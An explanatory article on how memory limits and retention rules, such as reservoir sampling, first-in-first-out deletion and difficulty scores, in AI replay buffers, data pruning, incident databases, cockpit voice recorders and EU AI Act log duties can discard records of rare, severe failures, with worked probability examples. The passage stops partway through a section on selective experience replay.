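# What safety systems keep and discard about rare failures when memory is limited

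## Memory budgets, rare failures and the odds of keeping one example

A memory budget is a fixed limit on how many records a system may store, replay or review. AI systems that keep learning from experience have such limits, and so do the people who collect reports of AI failures. When the budget is full, a retention rule determines which records stay. The choice hardly matters for ordinary records, since plenty of similar ones remain, but it can matter a great deal for rare failures. A rare failure is one that makes up a very small share of all records and does serious harm when it occurs. There may be only a handful of examples to learn from, and a rule that discards 99% of all records can easily discard all of them.

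### Four kinds of memory

A replay buffer stores past examples that a model trains on again while it learns new things. *Online Continual Learning* (Bidaki, Mohammadkhah and colleagues, 2025), a review of 81 methods for learning from a live stream of data, lists replay among the main remedies for forgetting. The buffer can store anything the model has just encountered, such as a photograph and its label or a stretch of a game with the moves and the score. The memory budget limits how many examples it can hold. An algorithm discards examples, usually one at a time, without human review.

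In data pruning, a developer who has more examples than they want to train on scores each one before training starts and drops those that rank too low. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes pruning part of the training data for Jupiter-N, a 120-billion-parameter language model that Locai Labs made by training NVIDIA's open model Nemotron 3 Super further. Drayson began with 226,000 recorded sessions of AI work at a computer terminal and kept the 30,000 (about 13%) on which Nemotron was most uncertain. To measure uncertainty, Drayson had Nemotron read the opening of each task and produce 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), then computed how widely it spread its probability over the 20 most likely tokens at each step.

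Developers often use a small replay set when they fine-tune a finished model, or train it further for a new job, because fine-tuning can weaken earlier behaviour, including the refusal of dangerous requests, even when the new data are harmless. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, mixed 500 safety examples into every 5,000 examples of a new task. Of these, 350 paired a harmful prompt with a refusal and 150 paired a harmless prompt with a helpful answer. The budget here is a share of the training run, and too much safety replay can lead a model to refuse harmless requests. Developers discard examples through the filters they write. In this case the filter admitted a harmful prompt only if the original model already refused it, which excluded the prompts the model was failing on before fine-tuning began.

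An incident database collects reports of harm from AI systems in use. The AI Incident Database, a public archive launched in 2020, takes in mostly press reports. Under the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), its editors admit an event if a source describes a specific harm or near harm that probably would not have happened in the same way without the AI. The archive is limited by its editors' time, not by disk space. Two years after the launch, *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) reported a backlog of submissions that did not meet the admission criteria, and warned that indexing every separate event by hand would quickly overwhelm the staff. Editors therefore do the discarding themselves when they turn a report away, attach it to an incident already on file, or leave it in the queue.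 Much harm never reaches them, which *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) attributes to systemic underreporting. It therefore treats even a database that overcounts some incidents as a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm.

### Frequency and severity

Rarity and severity are measured separately. Frequency is the share of records, or of uses, in which a failure occurs, and severity is how much harm follows when it does. The European Union's AI Act also separates the two in its definitions, which are on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. It defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but a single event can be a "serious incident" based on its outcome alone, such as a death or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

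Low frequency is also less comforting than it looks. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that developers test a language model on hundreds or thousands of queries, whereas a model in public use answers billions a day. If query number i has probability pᵢ of producing some behaviour, then the chance that n queries produce it at least once is

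1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a failure, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 0.1% chance of finding it, and 10 million queries will almost certainly produce it. When someone does record the failure, that record may well be the only one.

Suppose a retention rule uses only how common a record is and how large the model's error on it was. If a chatbot gives the wrong year for a film and the wrong dose for a medicine, the two mistakes can be equally common. They can also have the same error, which in training is usually measured by how low a probability the model gave the right answer. The rule would then treat the two records alike, even though the wrong dose can harm the person who takes the medicine. The training program doesn't measure that harm, so somebody has to add that information.

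Jupiter-N's score has this property. It depends on the opening of a task and the next 32 tokens the model produces, so nothing that happened later in a session, harmless or destructive, could change the session's rank. Such a score may still keep severe failures. Drayson argues that unfamiliar tasks are also more likely to go wrong. If so, an informativeness score (an estimate of how much an example would teach a model) might keep more failures than chance would, but it would do so regardless of their severity.

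### Deletion, disuse and summary

The simplest way to lose a rare failure is to delete its record, which no later change to the training program can restore.

Disuse is harder to notice because the record is still there, but training hardly ever draws it. If the program draws at random from a buffer of 1,000 records, each one comes up once in a thousand draws on average. *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues, 2018) describes the effect of a shrinking share in an experiment with game-like tasks. An agent cycled through three tasks, with a fourth inserted at different points in the cycle. When the agent learned only from its buffer, it did markedly worse on the fourth task the later that task arrived, because the task's records then made up a smaller part of what training drew. The problem went away when half of the training came from new experience. That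 remedy is less useful for a rare failure than for an ordinary task, since new experience of the failure may not come for a very long time.

In the remaining case, the record survives but loses its detail. The AI Incident Database gives each incident one description of about 500 characters, no matter how many reports cover it. Atherton and McGregor also have editors store the full text of each report, so readers can still look up the details. If an archive kept only the descriptions, its users could still learn that a car hit a pedestrian, but perhaps not that the sun was low or a sensor was faulty.

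These losses need different remedies. A program can start drawing a neglected record more often. It can recover lost detail only if someone kept the original. Only a better retention rule, applied when a record arrives or comes up for removal, can protect it from deletion.

### Reservoir sampling

The natural baseline for any retention rule is one that pays no attention to content. Reservoir sampling is that rule. It keeps a uniform random sample of a stream whose length nobody knows in advance. Vitter (1985), in *Random Sampling with a Reservoir*, credits the basic version to Alan Waterman. For a buffer with k places it goes like this:

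1. Store the first k records.
2. When record number t arrives, with t greater than k, admit it with probability k/t. Otherwise drop it.
3. If the record gets in, pick one of the k stored records at random and overwrite it.

After t records, every one of them, first or last, is in the buffer with probability k/t. For the newest record this is true by construction. For an older one, suppose the claim held a step earlier, so that the record was in the buffer with probability k/(t − 1). The newcomer overwrites it with probability (k/t) × (1/k) = 1/t, so it survives the step with probability (t − 1)/t. Multiply the two:

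k/(t − 1) × (t − 1)/t = k/t.

The claim is certainly true when t equals k, because then everything is in the buffer, and so it holds from there on.

Vitter also calculated how many records from a stream of N ever enter a sample with k places, even briefly. The number is roughly k × (1 + ln(N/k)), or about 7,900 for a million records and 1,000 places. More than 99% of the stream never enters, so a rare failure is far more likely to be rejected on arrival than to be stored and later replaced.

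The rule needs no labels and no knowledge of what is coming, which explains much of its popularity. Brignac, Lobo and Mahalanobis (2023), in *Improving Replay Sample Selection and Storage for Less Forgetting in Continual Learning*, correctly object that it does not distinguish informative records from redundant ones, and most rival rules exist for this reason. Brignac et al. also say that in practice it favours examples from earlier tasks. If applied to the final buffer, this claim conflicts with the derivation above, because a correct implementation gives every record the same chance of being kept, whatever its age. Early records do have a different advantage, because they spent time in a buffer with less competition and training had more opportunities to replay them.

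### Twenty failures in a million records

Suppose a stream holds 1,000,000 records, 20 of them rare failures, and the buffer has 1,000 places. Under reservoir sampling each record ends up in the buffer with probability 1,000/1,000,000 = 0.001. The expected number of failures in the buffer is

20 × 0.001 = 0.02.

Each failure is missing with probability 0.999, so the chance that all 20 are missing is

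0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.980,

or about 98%. (Multiplying in this way treats the 20 as independent. Strictly they compete for the same places, but at these sizes the correction is too small to show.)

How large would the buffer have to be for a 95% chance of keeping at least one? The probability of keeping none must fall to 0.05:

(1 − k/1,000,000)²⁰ = 0.05
1 − k/1,000,000 = 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.861
k ≈ 139,000.

That is 139 times the original budget, and nearly 14% of everything that ever came in.

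| Places in the buffer | Expected failures kept | Chance of keeping at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 34,000 | 0.7 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 2 | 88% |
| 139,000 | 2.8 | 95% |

The same 1,000 places are enough for a more common failure. If the stream contains about 3,000 records of that failure, 0.3% of the total, the chance of keeping at least one is 95%. A rare failure can be lost even when the sampling is fair, because both the buffer and the number of records are small.

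Whether one surviving record is enough depends on how similar the 20 are. If they are near-copies of a single kind of accident, a system may be able to learn most of what they contain from one. If they are 20 different accidents, even the buffer of 139,000 places loses most of them, since it keeps fewer than three on average. A quota (a number of places reserved for one kind of record) could hold all 20 in 2% of the original 1,000 places, provided that something recognises them when they arrive.

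### Catastrophic forgetting and replay

A model that has already learned from an example can still need it later because of catastrophic forgetting, a network's loss of earlier abilities as it trains on new data. "Catastrophic" refers to the collapse of the old ability, not to harm in the world. This collapse happens because old and new tasks share the same weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Training changes those weights to lower the error on the current data, and if no old data are present, the calculation doesn't measure whether an old skill is getting worse.

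Replay puts the old data back into the calculation. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, write the quantity that training tries to reduce as

total loss = loss on the new task + λ × loss on the replayed data,

where λ sets how much weight the old material gets. A change to the weights that helps the new task and ruins an old one now raises the second term, and training looks for a different change. They showed the effect with a small language model of 2 million parameters that learned four exercises in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and addition modulo 1,000. Without replay, its accuracy on each earlier exercise collapsed as it learned the next. With replay it forgot nothing. The replayed share need not be large, either; *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) notes that even a small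 fraction of old data eases forgetting effectively.

The old examples in that demonstration came from the model itself. Before each new exercise the researchers froze a copy and had it generate examples of the earlier ones, so they stored no old examples. This may get around the memory budget for common material, but a model that reproduced its training data faithfully would produce our rare failure only about once in every 50,000 samples. The odds of having an example therefore depend on the number of generated samples in the same way they depended on the number of places. Marek and colleagues also found that a small model trained on so much data that it has little spare capacity must overwrite some old knowledge to take in anything new, whichever examples are chosen.

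In 2018, Rolnick and colleagues found that a small replay buffer worked almost as well as a much larger one. They trained an agent on three tasks in rotation for a total of 900 million frames, and used reservoir sampling to fill buffers of 450 million, 50 million and 5 million frames. The smallest held roughly 1 frame in 200. With that buffer, average scores over the whole of training were 30.33, 8.00 and 18.07 on the three tasks, compared with 31.40, 8.00 and 18.13 with the largest buffer and 17.99, 5.01 and 10.87 without replay. The agent forgot slightly more with the smallest buffer, which the researchers thought might come from overfitting, since it trained so often on the same few examples.

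The result is about tasks that each filled a large part of the stream. If the three took equal turns, even the smallest buffer held well over a million frames of each. That buffer kept 1 record in 200, so a failure with only 20 records would be absent from it about nine times in ten. An average would not reveal the loss either, because in the stream of a million records, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.002 percentage points if a model went from handling all 20 failures correctly to getting them all wrong.

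## Keeping only the most recent records

Many stores delete records by age alone, unlike reservoir sampling, which ignores age. Under first-in, first-out (FIFO) deletion, each new record overwrites the oldest one. The program only needs a pointer that moves through the slots in order and then returns to the start, and nobody has to label or score the records. The store keeps an unbroken account of the recent past, which helps someone reconstructing an accident more than a random sample of moments would.

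### The window

If a buffer has k places and r new records arrive each hour, a record stays for

W = k / r

hours. W is the window. Let D be the delay between a failure and the moment someone, or some program, needs its record. If D is longer than W, the record is gone. Neither severity nor rarity appears in that condition, so a fatal accident gets the same W as an uneventful afternoon. Traffic does appear in it. A service that doubles its number of users without adding storage halves its window, even if nobody touches the settings.

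In the earlier example of 20 failures in a million records, reservoir sampling turns nearly all of them away on arrival. FIFO admits everything, so all 20 get in, and in a buffer of 1,000 places each stays until 1,000 more records have arrived. If the failures fall at random points in the stream, both rules leave equally few of them in the buffer at the end, on average. They differ in how much training can do with the failures on the way. Suppose the program draws 32 records at random from the buffer each time a new one arrives. A given record then comes up 32/k times per arrival on average, and it stays for k arrivals, so over its whole stay training uses it about

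k × 32/k = 32

times. The buffer size cancels out. A buffer ten times larger spreads the same 32 uses over a period ten times longer but adds none. Every failure therefore gets a fair amount of training and then nothing, which would be fine if networks did not forget.

### How success empties the buffer

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error from rewards, and its own behaviour determines what goes into its buffer. This can produce a loop:

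1. Early in training the agent fails often. The buffer fills with failures, and the agent learns to avoid them.
2. Because it avoids them, it stops producing new examples.
3. The old examples reach the end of the window and drop out.
4. Training goes on with what is left. If the weights now shift so that the dangerous action looks attractive again, no record in the buffer raises the loss.
5. The agent fails again, and the fresh failures start the cycle over.

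Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, studied this loop in agents that use a deep Q-network (DQN). Such a network estimates Q(s, a), the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and plays well from then on. Apart from some random exploration, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. After a move that earns reward r and leads to state s′, training pulls the estimate towards the target

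y = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′),

which is the reward just received plus the best estimate available from the new state, with γ (at most 1) discounting the future. An obvious fix is to attach a huge negative reward to disasters. Lipton and colleagues explain why that would not last. The penalty reaches the estimates only through the records that contain it, and those leave the buffer like any others.

Adventure Seeker is a small game designed to bring the problem out. A player stands on a hill that slopes upward to the right, at a position s between 0 and 1, and starts each episode somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75. On every turn the player moves 0.01 to the left or right, with random noise of about the same size, and earns a reward equal to s. The episode ends if the player falls off either end. The solution is to move right below a single threshold and left above it.

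The DQN quickly learned a good policy, but with further training it collapsed into always moving right. A player who does that from the middle of the hill goes over the edge after about 50 turns, while one who stops short of the edge can collect reward indefinitely. The game is hard for a learner that loses old records because the reward keeps rising all the way to the edge. Once the falls have left the buffer, positions further right always have more reward in the remaining records.

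The other test was Cart-Pole, a standard exercise in which an agent keeps a pole upright on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The agent earns one point per step. The pole can fall to either side and the cart can run off either end of the track, so there are four ways to fail. There is a perfect policy that never drops the pole, but the DQN settled at a constant rate of catastrophes per turn, however long it trained.

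Deletion is only part of the explanation. Lipton and colleagues argue that the same thing happens to an agent that samples from everything it has experienced. Suppose an agent falls 100 times in its first 100,000 moves and then stops falling. One record in 1,000 is then a fall, so an agent that draws 32 records per move trains on a fall about once every 30 moves. A FIFO buffer that holds 100,000 records will have deleted all the falls after another 100,000 moves. An agent that kept everything would still have all 100 falls after 10 million moves, but it would train on one only about once every 3,000 moves. Simple agents that store a separate number for each state, instead of shared weights, do not have this problem.

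None of the experiments varied the size of the replay buffer, so they don't separate the harm done by deletion from the harm done by disuse. The networks for the two toy tasks were also tiny, with a single hidden layer of 128 units. These tasks are good evidence that the loop can occur in a problem with a known and easy solution, but they don't show how often it occurs in larger systems.

### Separate buffers for danger and safety

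The same paper's remedy, intrinsic fear, stores the states that precede catastrophes separately, so that newer records don't displace them. Alongside the DQN, the program trains a fear model, a second network that estimates the probability that a given state will lead to a catastrophe within a fixed number of moves, called the fear radius. The ordinary replay buffer works as before. When a catastrophe occurs, the program also copies the states within the fear radius into a danger buffer and the earlier states of that episode into a safe buffer.

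After every move, the fear model trains on a batch that is half danger states, with the label 1, and half safe states, with the label 0. The DQN then trains towards a lower target,

y − λ × F(s′),

where y is the old target and λ, the fear factor, sets the size of the penalty. If a move ends the episode, the target is simply r − λ. The agent no longer needs a recent fall in its replay buffer to learn that the edge is dangerous, because the fear model supplies a penalty at every step that comes near it.

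The danger buffer keeps every record, which is practical because catastrophes are rare: with a fear radius of 5, a thousand of them take up about 5,000 places. The even split also ensures that danger states are used in training, since they make up half of each batch even if safe states outnumber them 10,000 to 1. But it distorts the estimated probabilities. Suppose that, with those proportions, a particular state appears in the danger buffer once for every 1,000 times it appears in the safe buffer. In balanced batches it will appear ten times as often with the label 1 as with the label 0, so a well-trained fear model will estimate its danger at about 91%, when the true frequency is about 0.1%. An agent that relies on this model will be more cautious than the true risk justifies.

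How much reward might that timidity cost? Lipton and colleagues prove a bound for the case in which the fear model is accurate. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per turn, and let R(π) be the average reward of a policy π. If the best policy π* enters the danger zone with probability at most ε, then the policy π′ that is best once the penalty applies satisfies

R(π*) ≥ R(π′) ≥ R(π*) − λε.

The proof applies the fear penalty to the original best policy. That policy enters the danger zone with probability at most ε, and the penalty there is at most λ, so its score drops by at most λε. The policy that is best under the penalty must score at least that high, and removing the penalty can only raise its score.

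With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the agent gives up at most 0.005 per turn. In Adventure Seeker, however, λ was 40, so the same ε would allow a loss of 0.4, and ε = 0.025 would allow the agent to lose everything. The guarantee is useful where good behaviour stays well away from danger, but of little use for a surgeon's assistant or a racing car, whose best policy operates close to danger much of the time.

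A second theorem covers a fear model learned from N samples. If the agent plans with its normal discount factor, the expected loss from errors in the model shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N. Redrawing the same few disasters doesn't add new samples, so this guarantee is weakest when the model has had few distinct examples to learn from. Both theorems limit how much reward an agent gives up, but not how many catastrophes it has.

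The method worked well on the toy tasks. Every intrinsic-fear agent in Adventure Seeker stopped falling within 14 runs, and in Cart-Pole the method far outperformed the plain DQN. But the danger buffer had to keep enough of the lead-up to each disaster, because a record of the disaster alone would have been of little use. With a short radius in Cart-Pole, some agents survived for millions of moves while others kept failing. In the bad runs, the fear model gave a warning only in the last five moves before a catastrophe, too late to correct course. The final experiments used a radius of 20.

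Lipton and colleagues also tried sampling catastrophic states more often when updating the ordinary DQN, and found no improvement. They give no figures, so this is only weak evidence that retention isn't the whole problem. Replaying a fall probably teaches the network mainly about the final move, and it takes many updates before the network learns that earlier moves are dangerous too. The fear model labels those earlier moves as dangerous directly.

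The results were less uniform on three Atari games, where every lost life counted as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, the intrinsic-fear agents scored higher and died less. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the plain DQN earned no reward in the time allowed, while the intrinsic-fear agent learned to play. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the reward went up but the catastrophe rate stayed about the same. The researchers suggest that the agent may have found it worthwhile to lose lives in exchange for points, which would be reasonable for an agent with a fear factor of only 0.5. Keeping records of a failure makes it possible for a system to learn to avoid it, but the objective must also penalize the failure enough to outweigh the reward the system gives up by avoiding it.

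### The cockpit voice recorder

Aviation has used a physical FIFO buffer, the cockpit voice recorder, since 1966. It captures the pilots' conversation, their radio calls, and sounds such as alarms and engine noise. The first recorders held 30 minutes of audio. US rules later required two hours, after which the recorder overwrites its oldest audio. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's rule *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), the recorder runs from when the aircraft powers up until the aircraft powers down or someone deactivates the recorder.

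The recorder is good at preserving the worst accidents because a major crash usually cuts the electrical power, which stops the loop and saves the last two hours. After a near miss, the aircraft lands, taxis, and may take off again with the recorder still running. Someone has to realise that the event was serious and switch the recorder off before the loop overwrites it, so the loop tends to erase near misses that could have killed many people.

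The best-known example happened at San Francisco's airport shortly before midnight on 7 July 2017. Controllers had cleared Air Canada flight 759, an Airbus A320, to land on a runway, but its crew lined up with a parallel taxiway where four airliners were waiting. The aircraft descended to about 100 feet and flew over two of them before it began to climb. It landed safely on its second approach. Ross Aimer, a retired airline captain interviewed for Global News' *‘Important’ evidence erased after Air Canada jet’s near miss at San Francisco* (2017), estimated that a collision could have caused more than 1,500 casualties.

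The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is separate from the FAA, learned of the event 46 hours later, when the recording was already gone. According to NBC Bay Area's *Cockpit Voice Recording Erased After Air Canada's Near Crash at SFO*, this A320 was old enough that its recorder needed to hold only 30 minutes of audio. Flight-tracking data found by Global News showed that the aircraft flew for more than ten hours between 8 and 10 July, far longer than that limit or the longer one for newer aircraft.

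The investigators still had the flight data recorder and could interview the pilots, though people remember the outline of an event better than its details. The pilots said they did not recall seeing aircraft on the taxiway but that something had not looked right. The investigators also identified several serious safety issues, but they lacked direct evidence of how the crew had made its decisions: what the pilots said to each other on the approach, when they said it, and whether they sounded tired or overloaded.

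Counts of such losses differ slightly. The FAA cites an NTSB report for 14 events with overwritten recordings between 2003 and 2018, but its own table lists 15 for those years, including San Francisco. In a letter to the FAA, the NTSB (2024) refers more broadly to 33 events besides San Francisco and lists 14 further investigations that had lost audio since its 2018 recommendations. Seven of these later cases were serious runway incursions in 2023. These counts show that the loss recurs, but we can't calculate a rate from them because they don't include the number of investigations in which the audio survived.

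The NTSB list marks only three of the 14 later cases as having delayed notification. One of the others is the Alaska Airlines flight of 5 January 2024, whose cabin suddenly lost pressure over Oregon. Everyone on board knew at once that something had gone badly wrong, but the recording was still lost. Recognizing a failure promptly shortens D only if someone then stops the recorder or copies its contents.

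### From two hours to 25

The 2026 rule requires recorders on newly built US aircraft to keep the last 25 hours. It applies to airliners built since 16 May 2025, with later dates for smaller aircraft. European rules already required this for aircraft over 27,000 kilograms built after the start of 2021. Memory is cheap now. The FAA found that a 25-hour unit costs between almost nothing and about $5,209 more than a two-hour one, and it estimated the rule's total cost at no more than $69.7 million over 20 years, discounted at 7% a year.

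The agency could not estimate how much safer the extra audio would make flying, so it calculated a break-even point. At the official value of $13.7 million for each death avoided, preventing five deaths in 20 years would roughly cover the cost. Flight 759 alone carried about 135 passengers. But a recording can prevent deaths only if investigators learn something from it and airlines or regulators then change what they do.

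Recorders with longer windows can still lose events. The San Francisco delay was 46 hours, but the recorder runs only while the aircraft has power. A 25-hour unit would have kept the approach if the power had been on for less than 25 of those hours, which is plausible given the flying time. In a 2013 case in Austin, Texas, where a crew lost pitch control during take-off, the notification delay was four days. An airliner powered for 12 hours a day fills a 25-hour recorder in about two days, so the recorder could still overwrite an event like that.

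Thirty-seven of the 114 submissions on the proposed rule raised privacy concerns. Pilots' unions feared leaks and misuse, and other commenters feared disciplinary action or scrutiny of earlier, unrelated flights. Some, including the Teamsters union, argued that crews would speak less freely if more of their talk stayed on record. That would affect safety too, because a pilot who hesitates to voice a doubt makes the flight less safe and the recording less informative. The FAA replied that its rules bar it from using the recordings for civil penalties or action against a pilot's certificate. But it also said that it has no control over what an airline does with a recorder it owns, which leaves much of the concern unaddressed.

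The agency left existing aircraft out of the rule. The NTSB had objected to this in advance, because an airplane can fly for more than 40 years. The two bodies disagreed about the size of the job:

| | FAA | NTSB |
|---|---|---|
| Existing aircraft to refit | 23,273 | about 13,500 |
| Cost of equipment at $25,000 each | $582 million | $338 million |

The FAA counted some small passenger aircraft and cargo aircraft that the NTSB's search left out. L3Harris, which makes recorders, said $25,000 was too high a price.

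Congress settled most of the dispute with a 2024 law that requires 25-hour cockpit voice recorders on existing airliners by 16 May 2030, although the NTSB's *Recommendations Spotlight Archive* states that airplanes in service will keep two-hour recorders unless their owners upgrade voluntarily. The FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*, a notice from August 2026, confirms that the deadline applies without any further rule. Until then, airlines may still use the two-hour recorders that erased the evidence in many of these cases. The law does not cover smaller existing aircraft outside the airlines.

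### Six months of AI logs

The EU's AI Act also sets a minimum period for keeping logs. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help to identify risks. Under the Commission's *Article 26*, deployers, the organisations that use these systems, must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change this requirement.

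The duty does not apply yet. Under an amendment the European Union adopted in July 2026, it will take effect on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as remote biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Systems on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

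Keeping records for six months would have been long enough to cover every notification delay in the aviation cases. Some AI failures also come to light quickly. If a false face match leads to an arrest, the person arrested will probably complain within days. Failures can take longer to find when no single case looks wrong. A rejected job applicant sees only one decision and can't tell that a screening system rejects nearly everyone with a certain kind of career break. Someone has to compare many decisions to find the pattern, and that may not happen until a researcher or a court asks for them.

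The delay is longer still when failures are rare. Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases a day and fails badly in one case per million, or once every 100 days on average. Suppose also that an investigator needs three examples to see that they have a common cause. If the deployer deletes logs after 180 days, it will have an average of 1.8 failures on file, and the chance of having at least three at any time is about 27%. On average, the third failure occurs about 200 days after the first, by which time the first log has been deleted. A system with the same failure rate that handled a million cases a day would have about 180 examples on file. The six-month minimum is therefore least adequate for systems with few users and for failures that are rare even in large systems.

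Deployers may also delete logs long before the deadline for imposing fines. The European Union amendment gives the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, five years from an infringement to fine the companies it supervises. These are mainly very large online platforms and search engines, and companies that build a system on their own general-purpose model. A deployer that treats six months as sufficient could lawfully delete the relevant logs four and a half years before that deadline. The requirement that the period suit the system's purpose may oblige some deployers to keep logs longer, but the article does not specify how much longer.

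The amendment provides something like the switch that stops a cockpit recorder. The AI Office may order a company it supervises to keep all data and documents the office needs to assess compliance. Such an order can exempt a log from routine deletion for as long as an investigation lasts, but only if someone becomes suspicious while the log still exists.

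## Keeping the examples that a model finds difficult

First-in, first-out deletion and reservoir sampling ignore what a record contains. Many developers instead keep the records that a model handles badly, reasoning that it has little left to learn from those it already handles well. A model that has seen a failure only a few times will probably handle it badly, so a rule that favours difficult records should keep it. Whether it does depends on which difficulty score the rule uses and when the program computes it.

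### Five informativeness scores

EL2N, short for error L2-norm, measures how far a model's prediction is from the correct label. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, define it for an example x with label y as

EL2N = average of ‖p(x) − y‖ over several training runs.

Here p(x) lists the probabilities that the model gives to each possible label, y has a 1 for the correct label and a 0 for every other, and the double bars stand for ordinary distance. Suppose there are two classes and the model gives the correct one a probability of 50%. The score is

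√((0.5 − 1)² + (0.5 − 0)²) = √0.5 ≈ 0.71.

If the model later gives the correct class 99%, the same example scores

√((0.99 − 1)² + (0.01 − 0)²) = √0.0002 ≈ 0.014.

The highest possible score with two classes is √2, or about 1.41, for an example that the model gets wrong with complete certainty. Some authors, including Moser, Shanbhag and colleagues (2025) in *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature*, square the distance. This changes the scores but not how the examples rank within a single run.

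The gradient norm, or GraNd, measures how strongly an example pushes on the model's weights:

GraNd = average of ‖∇ loss(x, y)‖,

where ∇ loss lists how steeply the loss changes with each weight. Paul and colleagues prove that leaving an example out of one training step changes the rate of improvement on any other example by at most a constant times this norm. An example with a tiny gradient therefore makes little difference to that step. A large gradient guarantees nothing, because the pushes from several examples can cancel out. EL2N is a cheaper approximation of GraNd that becomes accurate after a few epochs, or passes through the training data.

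A forgetting event occurs when a model misclassifies an example it used to classify correctly. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues, 2018) counted these events for each training example. Models forgot some examples often and others never, and the researchers could leave out a large share of the data without losing accuracy.

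Dynamic uncertainty, from *Large-scale Dataset Pruning with Dynamic Uncertainty* (2023), measures how much the model's prediction moves around during training. For a window of J epochs it is the standard deviation

U = √( Σ (pⱼ − p̄)² / (J − 1) ),

where pⱼ is the probability of the correct label in epoch j and p̄ is the mean over the window. The program slides the window through training, averages the results, and keeps the examples with the highest averages. *Effective Data Pruning through Score Extrapolation* (2025) uses windows of ten epochs.

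In reinforcement learning the usual score is the temporal-difference (TD) error,

δ = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

This is the DQN's training target minus its current estimate. A large δ, positive or negative, means a move turned out much better or worse than the network predicted, so researchers often call its size "surprise".

These scores can differ completely for a failure that the model never learns. The table gives three of them for a two-class example over ten epochs.

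| Probability of the correct label | Average EL2N | Forgetting events | Dynamic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% throughout | 0.014 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternating, 20% then 80% | 0.71 | 4 | 0.32 |
| 1% throughout | 1.40 | 0 | 0 |

EL2N ranks an example that the model always gets wrong at the top. A plain count of forgetting events ranks it the same as the easiest example, since a model can't forget what it never learned, so a developer who uses the count has to treat such examples separately. Dynamic uncertainty also ranks them low by design, because it favours uncertain examples over both easy and hard ones, as *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty* (2025) notes.

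### When the program computes the score

A rule might keep the 1,000 records with the highest EL2N from the earlier stream of a million records with 20 rare failures. Early in training, the model gives the correct answer to each failure a probability of only 5%, so each scores 1.34. The rule keeps all 20 unless more than 980 other records score higher. After the model has trained on the failures many times, that probability rises to 99% and their scores fall to 0.014. The model still gives the correct answer a probability of only 60% on thousands of ambiguous but harmless records, which score 0.57, so the rule now discards all 20 failures.

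At this budget, late scoring is hardly worse than chance, because reservoir sampling would keep only 0.02 failures on average. The difference is much larger when the budget is half of all records. Reservoir sampling then keeps about 10 of the 20 failures and early scoring keeps all 20, while late scoring keeps none if the model has learned the failures better than it has learned a typical record.

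Dropping a failure that the model has already learned can still do harm, because in data pruning the network that scores the examples is often not the one that developers will use. Paul and colleagues trained their final networks from new random weights on the reduced dataset, so those networks did not inherit anything the scoring networks had learned from the discarded examples. Even a network that continues training can forget a failure it learned earlier.

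Scoring too early doesn't work either. Paul and colleagues first reported good results with GraNd scores from untrained networks, but withdrew them after Kirsch traced them to a software bug. Using EL2N scores computed after a few epochs of training, they dropped half of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and slightly improved accuracy. They averaged the scores over ten training runs because scores from a single network were less reliable.

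Programs differ in how often they measure difficulty. In data pruning, they usually compute each score once, as Drayson did for Jupiter-N, so whether a failure is kept depends on its score at one point in training. A replay buffer can instead score each record when it arrives and never update the score. A failure then keeps its place after the model learns it, but the buffer has to compare scores from different stages of training. Nearly every record gets a high difficulty score when the model is new, so ordinary records from the first hours can keep a serious failure that arrives months later out of the buffer.

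The remaining option is to update a record's score whenever training uses the record. The score then reflects the model's current ability more closely, but it falls as the model learns to handle the failure, which moves the record closer to deletion. If the record is deleted and the model later forgets how to handle the failure, training can no longer use the record to correct the model, as in a FIFO buffer.

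### Four rules at five intersections

In *Selective Experience Replay for Lifelong Learning*, Isele and Cosgun (2018) tested how keeping difficult examples affects memory over a series of tasks. A simulated car had to get through intersections without signs. Its route was fixed, so the agent only chose when to go and how long to wait. The agent learned five tasks in turn, with 10,000 experiences of each: turning right, turning left, turning left across two lanes, driving straight across, and crossing a six-lane road. Collisions and timeouts both counted as failures.

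With an unlimited buffer, a single network learned all five tasks and did better than separate networks given the same amount of training. It forgot earlier tasks when the buffer was FIFO and held only 1,000 experiences. For instance, training on the six-lane crossing lowered its success on the right turn, the simple left turn and the straight crossing. The smaller buffer could hold only a tenth of one task's experiences, so most of the time it contained nothing from earlier tasks.

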